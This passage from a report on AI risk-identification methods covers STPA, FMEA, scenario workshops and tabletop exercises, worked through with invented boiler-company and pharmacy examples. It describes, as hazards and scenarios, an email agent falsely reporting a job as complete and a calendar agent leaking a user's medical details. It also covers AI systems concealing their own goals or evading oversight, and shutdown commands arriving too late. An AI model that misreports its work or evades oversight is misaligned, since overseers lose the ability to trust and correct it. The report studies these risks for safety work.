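The **structured what-if technique** is quicker and looser. A facilitator takes a larger piece of the system, such as the whole email service, and asks questions that begin "what if" or "how could", guided by a short list of topics. For example, the facilitator might ask "What if two customers have the same name?" or "What if the calendar is down?" A team can finish in an afternoon, but the result depends more on who takes part.

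**FMEA** works from the bottom up. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) set out the steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The team lists the functions of each part, the ways each function can fail, and the effect and cause of each failure. It also notes how anyone would detect the failure, then gives three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

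(Rismani and colleagues describe the third score as rising with the chance of detection, but the product makes sense only if failures that are hard to detect score high.)

Multiplying the scores can rank a minor failure above a dangerous one. If the agent overlooks a message about a gas leak, the team might score that 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. If the agent misspells customers' names, the score might be 3 × 7 × 3 = 63. Teams that use FMEA would do well to review every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

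A team uses a **fishbone diagram** to trace an accident back to its causes. They write the accident at the head of the fish, draw a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people, methods and management, and keep asking why. They might find that the customer was still using the boiler because she never saw the notice, which had gone to the previous owner of the house. Koessler and Schuett like the method because it is simple and takes little time, but they point out that it can't represent feedback loops and may only organize what the team already knew. It needs an accident to start from, so it is better at finding new causes than new kinds of harm.

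### STPA applied to an email agent

STPA starts from the idea that accidents often happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The analysts treat safety as a matter of control, and ask who or what gives instructions to what, and how it finds out the result. It has four stages, which Mylius (2025) describes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*:

1. Define the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions.
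2. Draw the control structure.
3. Go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

For the boiler company, the losses include death or injury, burglary and the loss of customers' trust. Losses need not be physical, and *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, counts a loss of fairness among them. The control structure looks like this:

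```
            SERVICE MANAGER
     |                        ^
     | instructions,          | daily summary
     | stop command           | written by the agent
     v                        |
               AI AGENT
     |                        ^
     | sends email            | replies, customer records,
     |                        | engineers' calendar
     v                        |
     CUSTOMERS AND ENGINEERS
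     (through an email provider)
```

The agent's only control action is sending an email. Analysts using STPA consider whether each of four cases could be unsafe: not sending one, sending one, sending one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping too soon or going on too long.

| Kind of unsafe control action | What the agent does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Files a message that mentions a smell of gas under "general enquiries" and does not email the emergency engineer | Gas is leaking and nobody is dealing with it |
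| Provided | Confirms an appointment to someone posing as a customer, and includes the code to the customer's key safe | A stranger can get into the house |
| Wrong time or order | Tells a customer that the boiler is ready when the engineer's calendar slot ends, before the gas test result is in | A customer is using a boiler that may have failed its test |
| Wrong duration | Sends 2,000 recall notices, reaches the email provider's daily limit and stops | 3,000 owners are using a dangerous boiler, and the company thinks it has warned them |

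A red team would very probably have found the second hazard. Getting a model to reveal private data is one of the first things testers try, and the key-safe code would appear in the output. The team might have found the first hazard if a tester had thought to pose as a customer in an emergency and then checked whether the engineer got an email. Testers who are judging the emails the agent sends can easily overlook one it doesn't send.

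Adversarial testing would probably have missed the other two, because both involve polite, correctly worded emails and no attacker. A tester who tried the recall with ten made-up addresses would never have reached the limit. An ordinary software test with the full list might have reached it, so adversarial testing is not the only alternative to a workshop.

In the fourth stage the analysts look for causes. Suppose the email provider accepts the whole batch but holds back the messages that exceed the limit. The agent records the job as done and says so in its summary, which is the manager's only source of information, so nobody notices until an owner is hurt. One remedy is to have the provider send its delivery count straight to the manager. The analysts would write the requirement as the opposite of the hazard, for example that every affected owner must get a notice or a phone call within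 24 hours.

The same four questions apply one level up, to the manager's stop command. If the agent starts sending everyone a wrong price at nine in the morning and the summary arrives at six in the evening, the manager will stop it nine hours too late. Red teamers who tested only the agent would have no reason to check when the manager reads the summary.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send email. In their example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. Although no one has attacked the agent, it moves the meeting and tells her colleagues why.

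The team adapted STPA by listing everyone affected, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting want to hear of changes promptly. The team turned these values into two requirements, then into two rules precise enough for software to enforce. One rule forbids emails containing information the recipient should not see, and the other makes the agent email every attendee immediately after it changes an event. The team checked the rules with Alloy, a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them.

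That gives stronger assurance than a red-team exercise that finds no problems, but it covers only the team's written model of the agent and depends on correct labels for what is private. The leak was the example that motivated the paper, so the study is weak evidence that STPA would have revealed it to people who had not already thought of it.

### STPA on frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent working inside an AI company and found causes of harm, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown, that an earlier safety argument for the same setup had not spelled out. That argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be complete, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

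Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough comparison of methods so far. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they studied a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they pieced together from real developers' public documents. They wanted to know how staff could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. They set HAZOP aside because it assumes a clear design intent, and FMEA because it is less suited to risks that arise between components. Then they used three other methods:

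- **Systems-theoretic early concept analysis** treats a company's published policies as the first draft of a design and looks for gaps. The team found about 50 points where the controls were incomplete or inconsistent. For instance, the documents named someone who could widen the use of a model early but nobody who could narrow it again.
- **STPA** gave six losses and eight hazards. In one scenario, the safety staff make the right decision to shut the agent down, but a slow approval procedure or a delayed warning means that the command arrives after the damage.
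- The **functional resonance analysis method** looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people work. The team found four patterns. In one, reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, or before it, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code for themselves. In another, staff under the same pressure to be productive relax several safeguards a little at a time, so that all the safeguards weaken together.

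The third method comes closest to detecting chronic risks, because these patterns don't require anything to fail. But it is meant for people who can observe the work, and the team had only documents. Nobody yet knows whether reviewers at real AI companies behave this way. The team dropped two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control.

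The three methods produced different findings, which is a good reason to use more than one. Carlucci and colleagues also argue, without having tested it, that tests of the model alone would not have revealed any of these problems. This is plausible, since the problems are in the approval procedures and the reviewers' habits. The researchers acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They did not rank their findings because they had no data on how often anything goes wrong.

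STPA's inventors say that it finds more causes of accidents than other methods. Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested, and that STPA may find different causes instead of additional ones. The best practical evidence comes from a pilot, described by Mylius, in which Google applied STPA to the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects that had probably led to at least four major incidents. This is an impressive result, but Google ran the pilot and made that judgement itself, in hindsight, and the pilot covered conventional software services. A fairer test would be to give analysts the design of an AI system from before a serious incident, without telling them what happened, and check whether they identified the cause.

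### Searching by capability, knowledge and access

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) take a different route in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They classify the aspects of an AI system under four headings and have the assessor go through them one at a time:

- capabilities, or what it can do
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or human psychology
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act
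- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and natural systems that it could harm

Each heading branches through three further levels down to individual hazards. These hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add their own.

Assessors then use three techniques. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at the highest plausible level for this system, keep the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the boiler company, they might imagine that the agent can change every customer record as well as read it. One misunderstood instruction could then erase the service history of every boiler.

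The second technique distinguishes harms caused by incompetence from those caused by competence. An incompetent agent might invent a discount, while a competent one told by the company to sell service contracts might sell them to confused elderly customers who don't need them, and its sales figures would look excellent. Wisakanto and colleagues think that harms from competence are harder to predict and likely to be larger. In the third technique, assessors examine how aspects combine. For example, skill at persuasion makes access to customers' payment histories more dangerous.

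The result is a report card that rates each scenario's risk in broad bands instead of exact probabilities. The team chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. It criticises benchmarks, model evaluations and red teaming because they test only selected harms and establish only a lower bound on a model's capability. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that assessors find more risks with the new framework.

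In practice the framework resembles a very long what-if checklist. It should help a team that would otherwise think only of cyberattacks and biological weapons. It helps less than STPA with timing and missing feedback, and an assessor who went through all four headings could easily miss the email provider's daily limit.

### What practitioners made of the methods

Researchers did most of these analyses, but Rismani and colleagues consulted the people who would have to do them in practice. In the summer of 2022, they interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who managed or studied the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. In interviews that mostly lasted about an hour, they asked about current practice, explained FMEA and STPA, and collected first impressions of both methods.

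They concluded that both methods could give useful structure to disjointed and inconsistent assessments, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic after an earlier study with eight participants. Rismani and colleagues report that the earlier study found existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems. Teams had little incentive to use the tools and underestimated the effort that a robust system takes.

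These are the opinions of participants, most of whom had only just learned about the methods. Only two of the 30 were engineers, and engineers know best what the system actually does.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports a trial of FMEA and STPA on the development of text-to-image models. The lead author applied each method to the same three scopes, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours. That is far less than the 143 person-days Ofcom estimated for a first red-teaming exercise, though the two figures cover different work. Using both methods on the same scopes is a sensible way to compare them, but because one person led all six analyses, ideas from the first analysis of a scope could easily have carried over into the second.

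Language models may reduce the work further. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose causes for each unsafe control action and another sort those causes into groups. They treat the results as candidates, because a model's suggestions can skew which causes people consider.

### Systems without a fixed purpose

All these methods start from a description of what a system is for and what its boundaries are. A boiler has one purpose, but people use a foundation model for any task they can put into words. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper about robots that follow everyday instructions, argues that hazard analysis usually begins with a fixed list of functions, such as "Navigate" and "Lift", while the risk depends on what the user asks for. Lifting a box of books and lifting a pan of hot oil are the same function but carry different risks. Wisakanto and colleagues write that engineers can work out how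 likely a power grid is to fail from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but cannot break a neural network down into parts in the same way.

Analysts usually respond by analysing one deployment instead of the model. Doshi and colleagues argue for agents with a single task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. The model inside the boiler company's agent could also write poems or give tax advice, but it can affect the world only by sending email. The analysts can ask their four questions about sending email without listing everything the model can do.

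The reply works for three of the questions. An analyst can think of most of the ways an email might fail to go out, go out at the wrong time or reach only part of a list. "Sends an unsafe email", however, includes anything anybody could write, so this row of the table is almost as open-ended as the model. Red teaming is strongest on this row, so the company could sensibly give it to testers and work through the other three in a workshop.

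Analysts can also define the system they analyse as a single safeguard or tool, since its purpose is usually clear. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers carry out safety analyses. It identifies hazards that can arise whichever model the tool uses, including a call to the model that the tool never logs and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

But a narrow boundary leaves out some risks. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around the developer and left harm to society for a separate, higher-level analysis. Writing about safety arguments in general, Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may choose a conveniently small context and so exclude the risks outside it. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model to answer email, and each has done a sound analysis. An update that made the model worse at recognising emergencies would affect all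 of them at once, but no company's analysis would show this because its diagram omits the others.

Analysts can draw the system boundary wider, which may reveal slow harms as well as sudden ones. For example, a student might get correct homework answers from a chatbot but learn less. Her marks go up, so her teacher, who relies on homework as feedback when deciding what to teach next, moves on too early. A team could find this problem in an afternoon by asking what happens when that feedback is wrong, provided that its analysis included the classroom as well as the chatbot.

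## Scenario-building workshops

Participants in a scenario workshop ask how the world around a system might change, construct several possible futures, and examine each one for risks. Hazard analysts start instead from a diagram of the system's design. Workshops suit risks that depend on millions of people using AI at once, or on models that nobody has built yet, but the resulting stories are much harder to check than a diagram.

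### From a question to a list of risks

Suppose the body that regulates a country's pharmacies is worried about people who ask chatbots about their medicines. It invites 15 people, including pharmacists, patients, a drug wholesaler and an AI developer. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) The group works through six steps:

1. **Choose the question.** "AI and health" would be too broad to finish in a day. The organisers settle on "How safely will people here get and take their medicines in 2032?"
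2. **List the driving forces.** Participants write down anything that could change the answer, such as cheaper models, pharmacy closures, drug shortages, an ageing population and the law on who pays for bad advice.
3. **Select the critical uncertainties.** They rate each force for importance and uncertainty. The ageing population is important but nobody doubts it, so it goes into the background of every scenario. Two forces score high on both: whether most people use one chatbot or many, and whether high-street pharmacies survive.
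4. **Combine them.** Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures. In general, *n* such uncertainties give 2ⁿ, so a group with five of them has 32 and must discard most.
5. **Write each one out.** A page is usually enough, but it has to explain how the country got there from today. If nobody can say why the pharmacies closed, the group changes the scenario or drops it.
6. **Search each one for risks.** Participants ask who could get hurt, which safeguards would no longer work, and who would notice.

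In the future with one dominant chatbot and few pharmacies, a children's fever medicine runs short one winter. The chatbot suggests the same sensible alternative to every parent who asks, and by evening the alternative has sold out too. Red teamers judging each answer would have found nothing wrong. Participants can find this risk because they have imagined a whole country getting the same advice on the same day.

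A risk that appears in all four futures probably deserves attention first. If a risk appears in only one, the group can list signs that this future is arriving and ask the horizon scanners to watch for them.

### The futures wheel

A futures wheel gives participants a more systematic way to do the last step. They write one change in the middle of a sheet of paper and ask what would happen next. The answers are first-order consequences. Asking the same question about each answer gives second-order consequences, and asking it again gives third-order consequences. In a pilot reported in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) also tried a fourth round and found it redundant.

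The pharmacy group might write "Most people ask a chatbot about their medicines before they ask a pharmacist" in the middle, and get these chains:

| First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people visit pharmacies | Small pharmacies close | Patients who must take methadone in front of a pharmacist every day have further to travel, and some miss doses |
| People describe side effects to the chatbot instead of a pharmacist | The regulator receives fewer reports of side effects | A dangerous drug stays on sale for another year |
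| People ask questions that would embarrass them at a counter | More of them take their medicines correctly | Fewer of them end up in hospital |

Testing the chatbot could not reveal the first two risks, because the people harmed may never have used it. But every step in a chain is a guess. If each of the three steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the third-order consequence has a one in eight chance of occurring. The risks in the outer ring of a wheel are therefore the least certain as well as the least obvious.

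### Cross-impact analysis

In a futures wheel, a group maps the direct consequences of one change, then the consequences of those. In cross-impact analysis, the group estimates how each of several possible changes would affect the chances of the others.

| Development by 2032 | Chance overall | Chance if A happens | Chance if B happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One chatbot dominates | 40% | – | 60% |
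| B. A third of pharmacies close | 30% | 45% | – |
| C. Reports of side effects fall by half | 20% | 35% | 40% |

The numbers have to agree with one another, because there are two ways to calculate the chance that A and B both happen:

chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of B × chance of A if B happens

The left side is 40 per cent × 45 per cent, or 18 per cent, so the chance of A if B happens must be 18 ÷ 30, or 60 per cent. If the panel had first said 50 per cent, it would have contradicted itself and need to revise one of its answers.

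The table also changes which futures seem worth writing about. If the three developments were independent, the chance of all three would be 40% × 30% × 20%, or 2.4 per cent, and the group might leave out that combination. But if the panel also gives C a 60 per cent chance when A and B both happen, the chance of all three is 40% × 45% × 60%, or 10.8 per cent, more than four times as high.

MIT's Delphi study did not include this kind of question about its 24 risks, perhaps partly because of the work involved. Each risk can affect 23 others, so a full table would have 552 entries. Many groups use plus and minus signs instead of percentages, or examine only the pairs that seem likely to matter.

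### Britain's five futures for 2030

The British government has used these methods on AI twice. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the first set of scenarios, which the office prepared in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and published in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. They identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five broader ones. Taking the two extremes of each of the five gave 32 combinations. The team tested every extreme against every other and removed the combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

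The office scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Open access | Global cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the risks in the report's main findings were larger versions of existing ones: disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, easier access to harmful information and biased decisions. The report also warned that a few companies could gain enormous power, and that a very general system might be impossible to evaluate across all its uses. Experts singled out several abilities that would make future systems more dangerous, including self-improvement and evading human oversight.

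All five futures are difficult, but this is not evidence that a bad outcome is likely. The office wanted to test policies against the scenarios, so it assumed the UK government would do nothing new and left out largely benign futures.

By 2026 some of these futures looked much less plausible than others, and AI Disappoints, at least as the experts first imagined it, was already out of date. At the low end of the 2023 capability range, AI in 2030 would still only respond to requests under human oversight. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. It cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, showing that the length of software tasks the best models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

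The warning about cyberattacks has held up well. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The evidence on jobs is less clear. Hiring has slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and those most exposed to AI than for others, but there is little solid evidence that AI is the cause.

Each of the five scenarios scored access to AI at one extreme, either 1 or 5, whereas actual access has combined features of both. A few companies lead, but about three months later developers release models of similar ability that anyone can download and modify. Powerful companies and easily modified models therefore pose problems at the same time. The office had said that the real future would mix elements of its scenarios, but building them from opposite extremes made this mixture easy to overlook.

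The 2023 findings also did not mention emotional dependence on chatbots. The 2026 report lists human dependence on AI among the risks that could cause serious harm even without dramatic progress, and one scenario describes young people who rely on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. This chronic risk is hard to find by thinking mainly about capability, ownership and geopolitics. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the main uncertainties in its new scenarios also do not focus on social effects such as loneliness.

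The 2023 scenarios anticipated a good deal, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because five futures from opposite ends of each range were almost certain to include something that resembled 2026. The office also gave no probabilities, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a mistake.

### What the office changed in 2026

The new set has six uncertainties, because the office now treats the loss of jobs separately from how widely people use AI. Each has a five-point scale, which allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The office again chose five:

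- In **Slow Burn**, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected.
- In **Open Frontier**, progress slows but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best, and criminals use them widely.
- In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved and many new jobs appear.
- In **Transformation Economy**, AI of similar ability replaces large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
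- In **Take-Off**, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and the systems conceal goals of their own.

Take-Off is the successor to Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, but its safety score is 1 instead of 4. The office attributes the change partly to a merger with another 2023 scenario that already scored 1. Even so, a policy that worked well for the most advanced AI in the 2023 version might fail badly in the new one.

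Augmented Growth combines advanced AI with much global cooperation, which no scenario in the 2023 set did. In that set, cooperation scored above 2 only in the scenario where AI disappointed. The new scenario has its own risk, that countries agree on safety standards but cannot easily confirm that everyone is following them. A group would be unlikely to find that risk in scenarios where nobody agrees on standards. Organisers who must discard most of their combinations would benefit from keeping the list and briefly checking a few of the rejected ones for risks.

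### The OECD's Risk-Worlds and capability scenarios

Readers of the British scenarios start with futures and look for risks in them. Analysts using the OECD's "Risk-Worlds" method instead start with risks from a scan and place each one in several different futures. Polchar includes cross-impact analysis to explore how the risks affect one another. *Strategic Foresight and Scenario Planning for Emerging Critical Risks*, from the news site OODA Loop, describes Risk-Worlds as models for stress-testing strategies.

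For the pharmacy regulator, the candidate risk might be that a chatbot company goes bankrupt. The bankruptcy is a nuisance if people use many chatbots and still have a pharmacy nearby, but an emergency if nearly everyone uses that company's chatbot and the pharmacies have gone. The method could therefore show that the size of a risk depends on something other than the AI model. Starting from imagined futures is better for finding risks that no scan has picked up. A European Commission study took that approach and identified ten clusters of risks by searching several imagined worlds.

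The OECD has also published scenarios about AI itself. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, combined published research, expert interviews, foresight methods and extrapolation of past trends. They describe four possibilities for 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with substantial human help |
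| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Mental work of all kinds, as well as people do it or better |

The team scored AI in each scenario on nine kinds of ability, from language to handling physical objects, and added eight variants with names such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". It assigned no probabilities, but concluded from evidence up to October 2025 that nobody could rule out any of the four scenarios. The British office assumed in its June 2026 scenarios that even the slowest future would bring AI "substantially more capable" than existing systems, so the two bodies disagree about whether a plateau is worth planning for.

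These scenarios mainly describe what AI could do, so a workshop still has to work out what harm could result. The variants could help with this. For example, an AI system that can do a month's work but can't learn from its mistakes might repeat the same error for thousands of customers, each of whom thinks it is an isolated problem.

### Simulated agents, experts and lay people

In the futures-wheel study introduced above, Fröhling and colleagues tested whether language models could fill in the wheel. They chose four uses of AI, ranging from familiar to barely imagined: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a "death app" that matches people who want an assisted death with providers.

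For each use, six copies of GPT-4.1 mini worked separately through three rounds. Each copy had a different attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the third-round consequences were risks. The team repeated the process 30 times per use. Runs produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the use. After the software removed benefits and duplicates, an average of 27 to 47 distinct risks remained.

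The team also recruited 42 experts and 42 lay people online to fill in wheels, some with optional help from AI. Without AI help, the experts identified 7 to 17 distinct risks per use and the lay people identified 14 to 20. With AI help, the experts identified 23 to 32. Other experts then rated the risks without knowing who or what had produced them.

The raters judged 93 per cent of the risks that the agents named to be systemic, meaning that they could affect society widely. For the unaided people, the share was between 12 and 43 per cent in most cases, although the raters judged every risk that experts named for the death app to be systemic. They considered the risks that people named less original but more likely and more severe.

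Seven senior specialists also reviewed the agents' lists for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, and added 19 risks that they thought were missing. Each group contributed something different:

| Group | Examples of what it contributed |
|---|---|
| Simulated agents | Courts overloaded with cases about griefbots, conflicting national data laws, and profiling that starts with a toy and lasts for life |
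| Senior specialists | A child tells the toy about abuse and no adult ever hears of it, children grieve when a company discontinues the toy, and local governments use the death app to put pressure on vulnerable people |
| Lay people | Someone uses the death app against an unwilling person, and people end up on lists or lose their jobs |

The unaided people named no political or economic risks, and the agents named no environmental ones. The specialists' additions included the electronic waste from millions of discarded toys.

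In the example of the abused child, the toy might give a kind and sensible reply. The harm arises because the toy has no route to a teacher or the police, a gap that a specialist can notice by imagining what should happen next.

The figures probably overstate the agents' advantage on systemic risks. The agents were instructed to end with a systemic consequence, and they often used words such as "global" and "widespread", which make almost any risk sound systemic. The specialists, who considered the lists more closely, accepted about 75 per cent of the risks. They rejected some because they would apply to any AI product, such as data breaches, and others because the technology was unlikely to be the cause. For example, one specialist doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion".

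Each person in the study worked alone, so it also did not test a workshop. A pharmacist and a patient in the same room might have prompted each other to think of risks that neither would have named alone.

The number of distinct risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 runs, but the agents may still have missed many, since more runs of one model mostly reveal what that model tends to produce. Fröhling and colleagues warn that language models rearrange risks people have already anticipated, and they recommend using agents for breadth and people for judgement. This is sensible as long as the people write their own lists before seeing the agents' list, which could otherwise anchor them.

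### Stories written by the public

Some researchers ask members of the public to write stories instead of lists. In a 2024 study called *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos asked 106 Americans to write short stories about how personal chatbots might help or harm people, and why those effects mattered to them. The effects described varied with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, which is a reason to recruit widely. Fröhling and colleagues also cite a project in which lay people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan imagined how generative AI might affect education, public services and the arts.

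There is less evidence that the public names risks that experts have missed. Lay people in the futures-wheel study came up with more risks than the experts when neither group had help, but raters found few of the lay people's risks new. Lay people usually added a description of who would be harmed. An agent wrote about "regulatory fragmentation", while a lay participant worried that individuals would end up on lists or lose their jobs. A developer can act on the lay participant's worry more easily, for instance by checking who can see the names of its users.

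Members of the public also took part in the 2023 British project, commenting on the scenarios but not writing them. According to the Government Office for Science, they put safety above other goals and found risks easier to imagine than benefits. Organisers who want a balanced picture may therefore need to ask about benefits separately.

### Why stories help people find causes but mislead them about chances

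In a premortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, and then the members take turns reading theirs out. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts, because everyone has been told to explain a failure rather than predict one.

People who recommend premortems often cite a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on what they called prospective hindsight. Participants gave more reasons for an event when they were told that it had definitely happened than when they were told that it might happen. The researchers compared the explanations people gave but did not test whether they proved correct, so the result does not support the popular claim of a 30 per cent improvement in correctly identifying the causes of future events.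 The effect seems to come from treating the event as certain rather than from looking back at it. Generating more reasons is still useful for risk identification, where the aim is a longer list of candidates.

The same vividness distorts judgements of probability. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the typical estimate was about 0.1 per cent for the first and 0.5 per cent for the second. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in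 relations, which made the break easier to believe.

A well-written AI scenario consists almost entirely of such reasons. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance. Each added detail makes the story less likely, even as it makes it more convincing. Scenarios are not offered as predictions, as both the British office and the OECD say repeatedly, but a minister who has read three pages about AI systems with hidden goals will still form some impression of how likely such systems are.

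It therefore makes sense to use scenario workshops to find candidate risks and other methods to estimate their probabilities. The pharmacy regulator could reduce its story about the fever medicine to one sentence: "A shortage spreads because one chatbot recommends the same alternative to everyone." It could then ask experts who have not read the story about each step separately. It could also look for evidence the next time a medicine runs short, by asking the popular chatbots what to take instead and checking whether sales of the product they recommend rise.

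## Tabletop exercises and role-play games

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which players take roles and decide how to respond to a simulated crisis. Players have to specify details that a written scenario can skip, such as which official steps in, under what law and on whose information. The facilitator then tells them what happens next. Players often run into problems that nobody would have thought to write down, such as two agencies that each expect the other to act first.

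Much of the published work on AI exercises and games comes from RAND, which developed the Delphi method. Its researchers have run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, and have published accounts of some.

### Building and running an exercise

Suppose the pharmacy regulator from the scenario workshop wants to rehearse its story about the fever medicine, in which one popular chatbot recommends the same substitute to every parent and the substitute sells out too. (The exercise is as invented as the story.)

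1. **Set the objective.** Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, starts by asking clients why they want one, as Hurley reports in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*. "Being ready for AI" gives nobody anything to test. The regulator decides to find out whether it can get a chatbot company to change a piece of advice within 12 hours.
2. **Write the scenario.** Players should argue about the decision, not about whether the story could happen. In an exercise on rogue AI agents, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that everything else was much as it is today.
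3. **Assign the roles.** Players represent the interests of a post without imitating the person who holds it. The regulator invites its own duty officer, a wholesaler, a hospital manager and someone from a chatbot company.
4. **Prepare new information.** Organisers call these timed pieces of news "injects". Practitioners told Hurley about injects as small as a chief information officer stuck in a lift.
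5. **Play in turns.** In each turn an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, agree what they want to achieve and choose what to do. The facilitator keeps the discussion moving and rules on anything the script leaves open, such as whether a change to the chatbot takes an hour or a day.
6. **Debrief.** Players look back at their first decisions. Some of RAND's facilitators also ask them what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.
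7. **Analyse the notes.** Notetakers write down what the players argued about, what they wished they could do and which plans they wished somebody had written. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

The regulator's injects might look like this:

| Time in the story | New information | What players must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 pm | Forty pharmacies have run out of the substitute, and parents say a chatbot recommended it | Is this an emergency, and who is in charge? |
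| Friday, 8 pm | The chatbot company's press office has closed for the weekend | Who else at the company can change the answer? |
| Saturday, 9 am | The company offers to change the answer and asks what it should say instead | Can the regulator tell a private company what medical advice to give? |
| Saturday, 3 pm | The chatbot now tells parents to see a doctor, and two children's emergency departments are full | Does the regulator reverse its own advice? |

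The exercise reveals two problems that lie outside the model. On Friday evening, the duty officer discovers that the regulator's emergency plan lists a contact at every drug company but none at any chatbot company. On Saturday, the players learn that "see a doctor", an answer most red teamers would approve of, can overwhelm a hospital when every parent gets it at once.

The objective also lets the regulator measure whether the players got the advice changed within 12 hours. A security researcher complained to Hurley that many organisations skip this step and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

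### RAND Europe's exercises with senior officials

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

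In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the players' own government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download this model and run it on their own computers, so ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helps them.

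The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one, or whether this was an unusually severe set of incidents for the cybersecurity agency to handle, instead of responding. A threshold could be as simple as convening the cabinet if attacks disable hospitals in three regions on the same day.

They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them, and the developer had an interest in playing down the risk. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a business that the state had treated as a strategic asset. But participants saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers. A government that made sharing this information a condition of its money beforehand would be in a much better position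 when the attacks began.

Several other things were missing:

- The national agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed their critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so players could not tell which ones to protect first.
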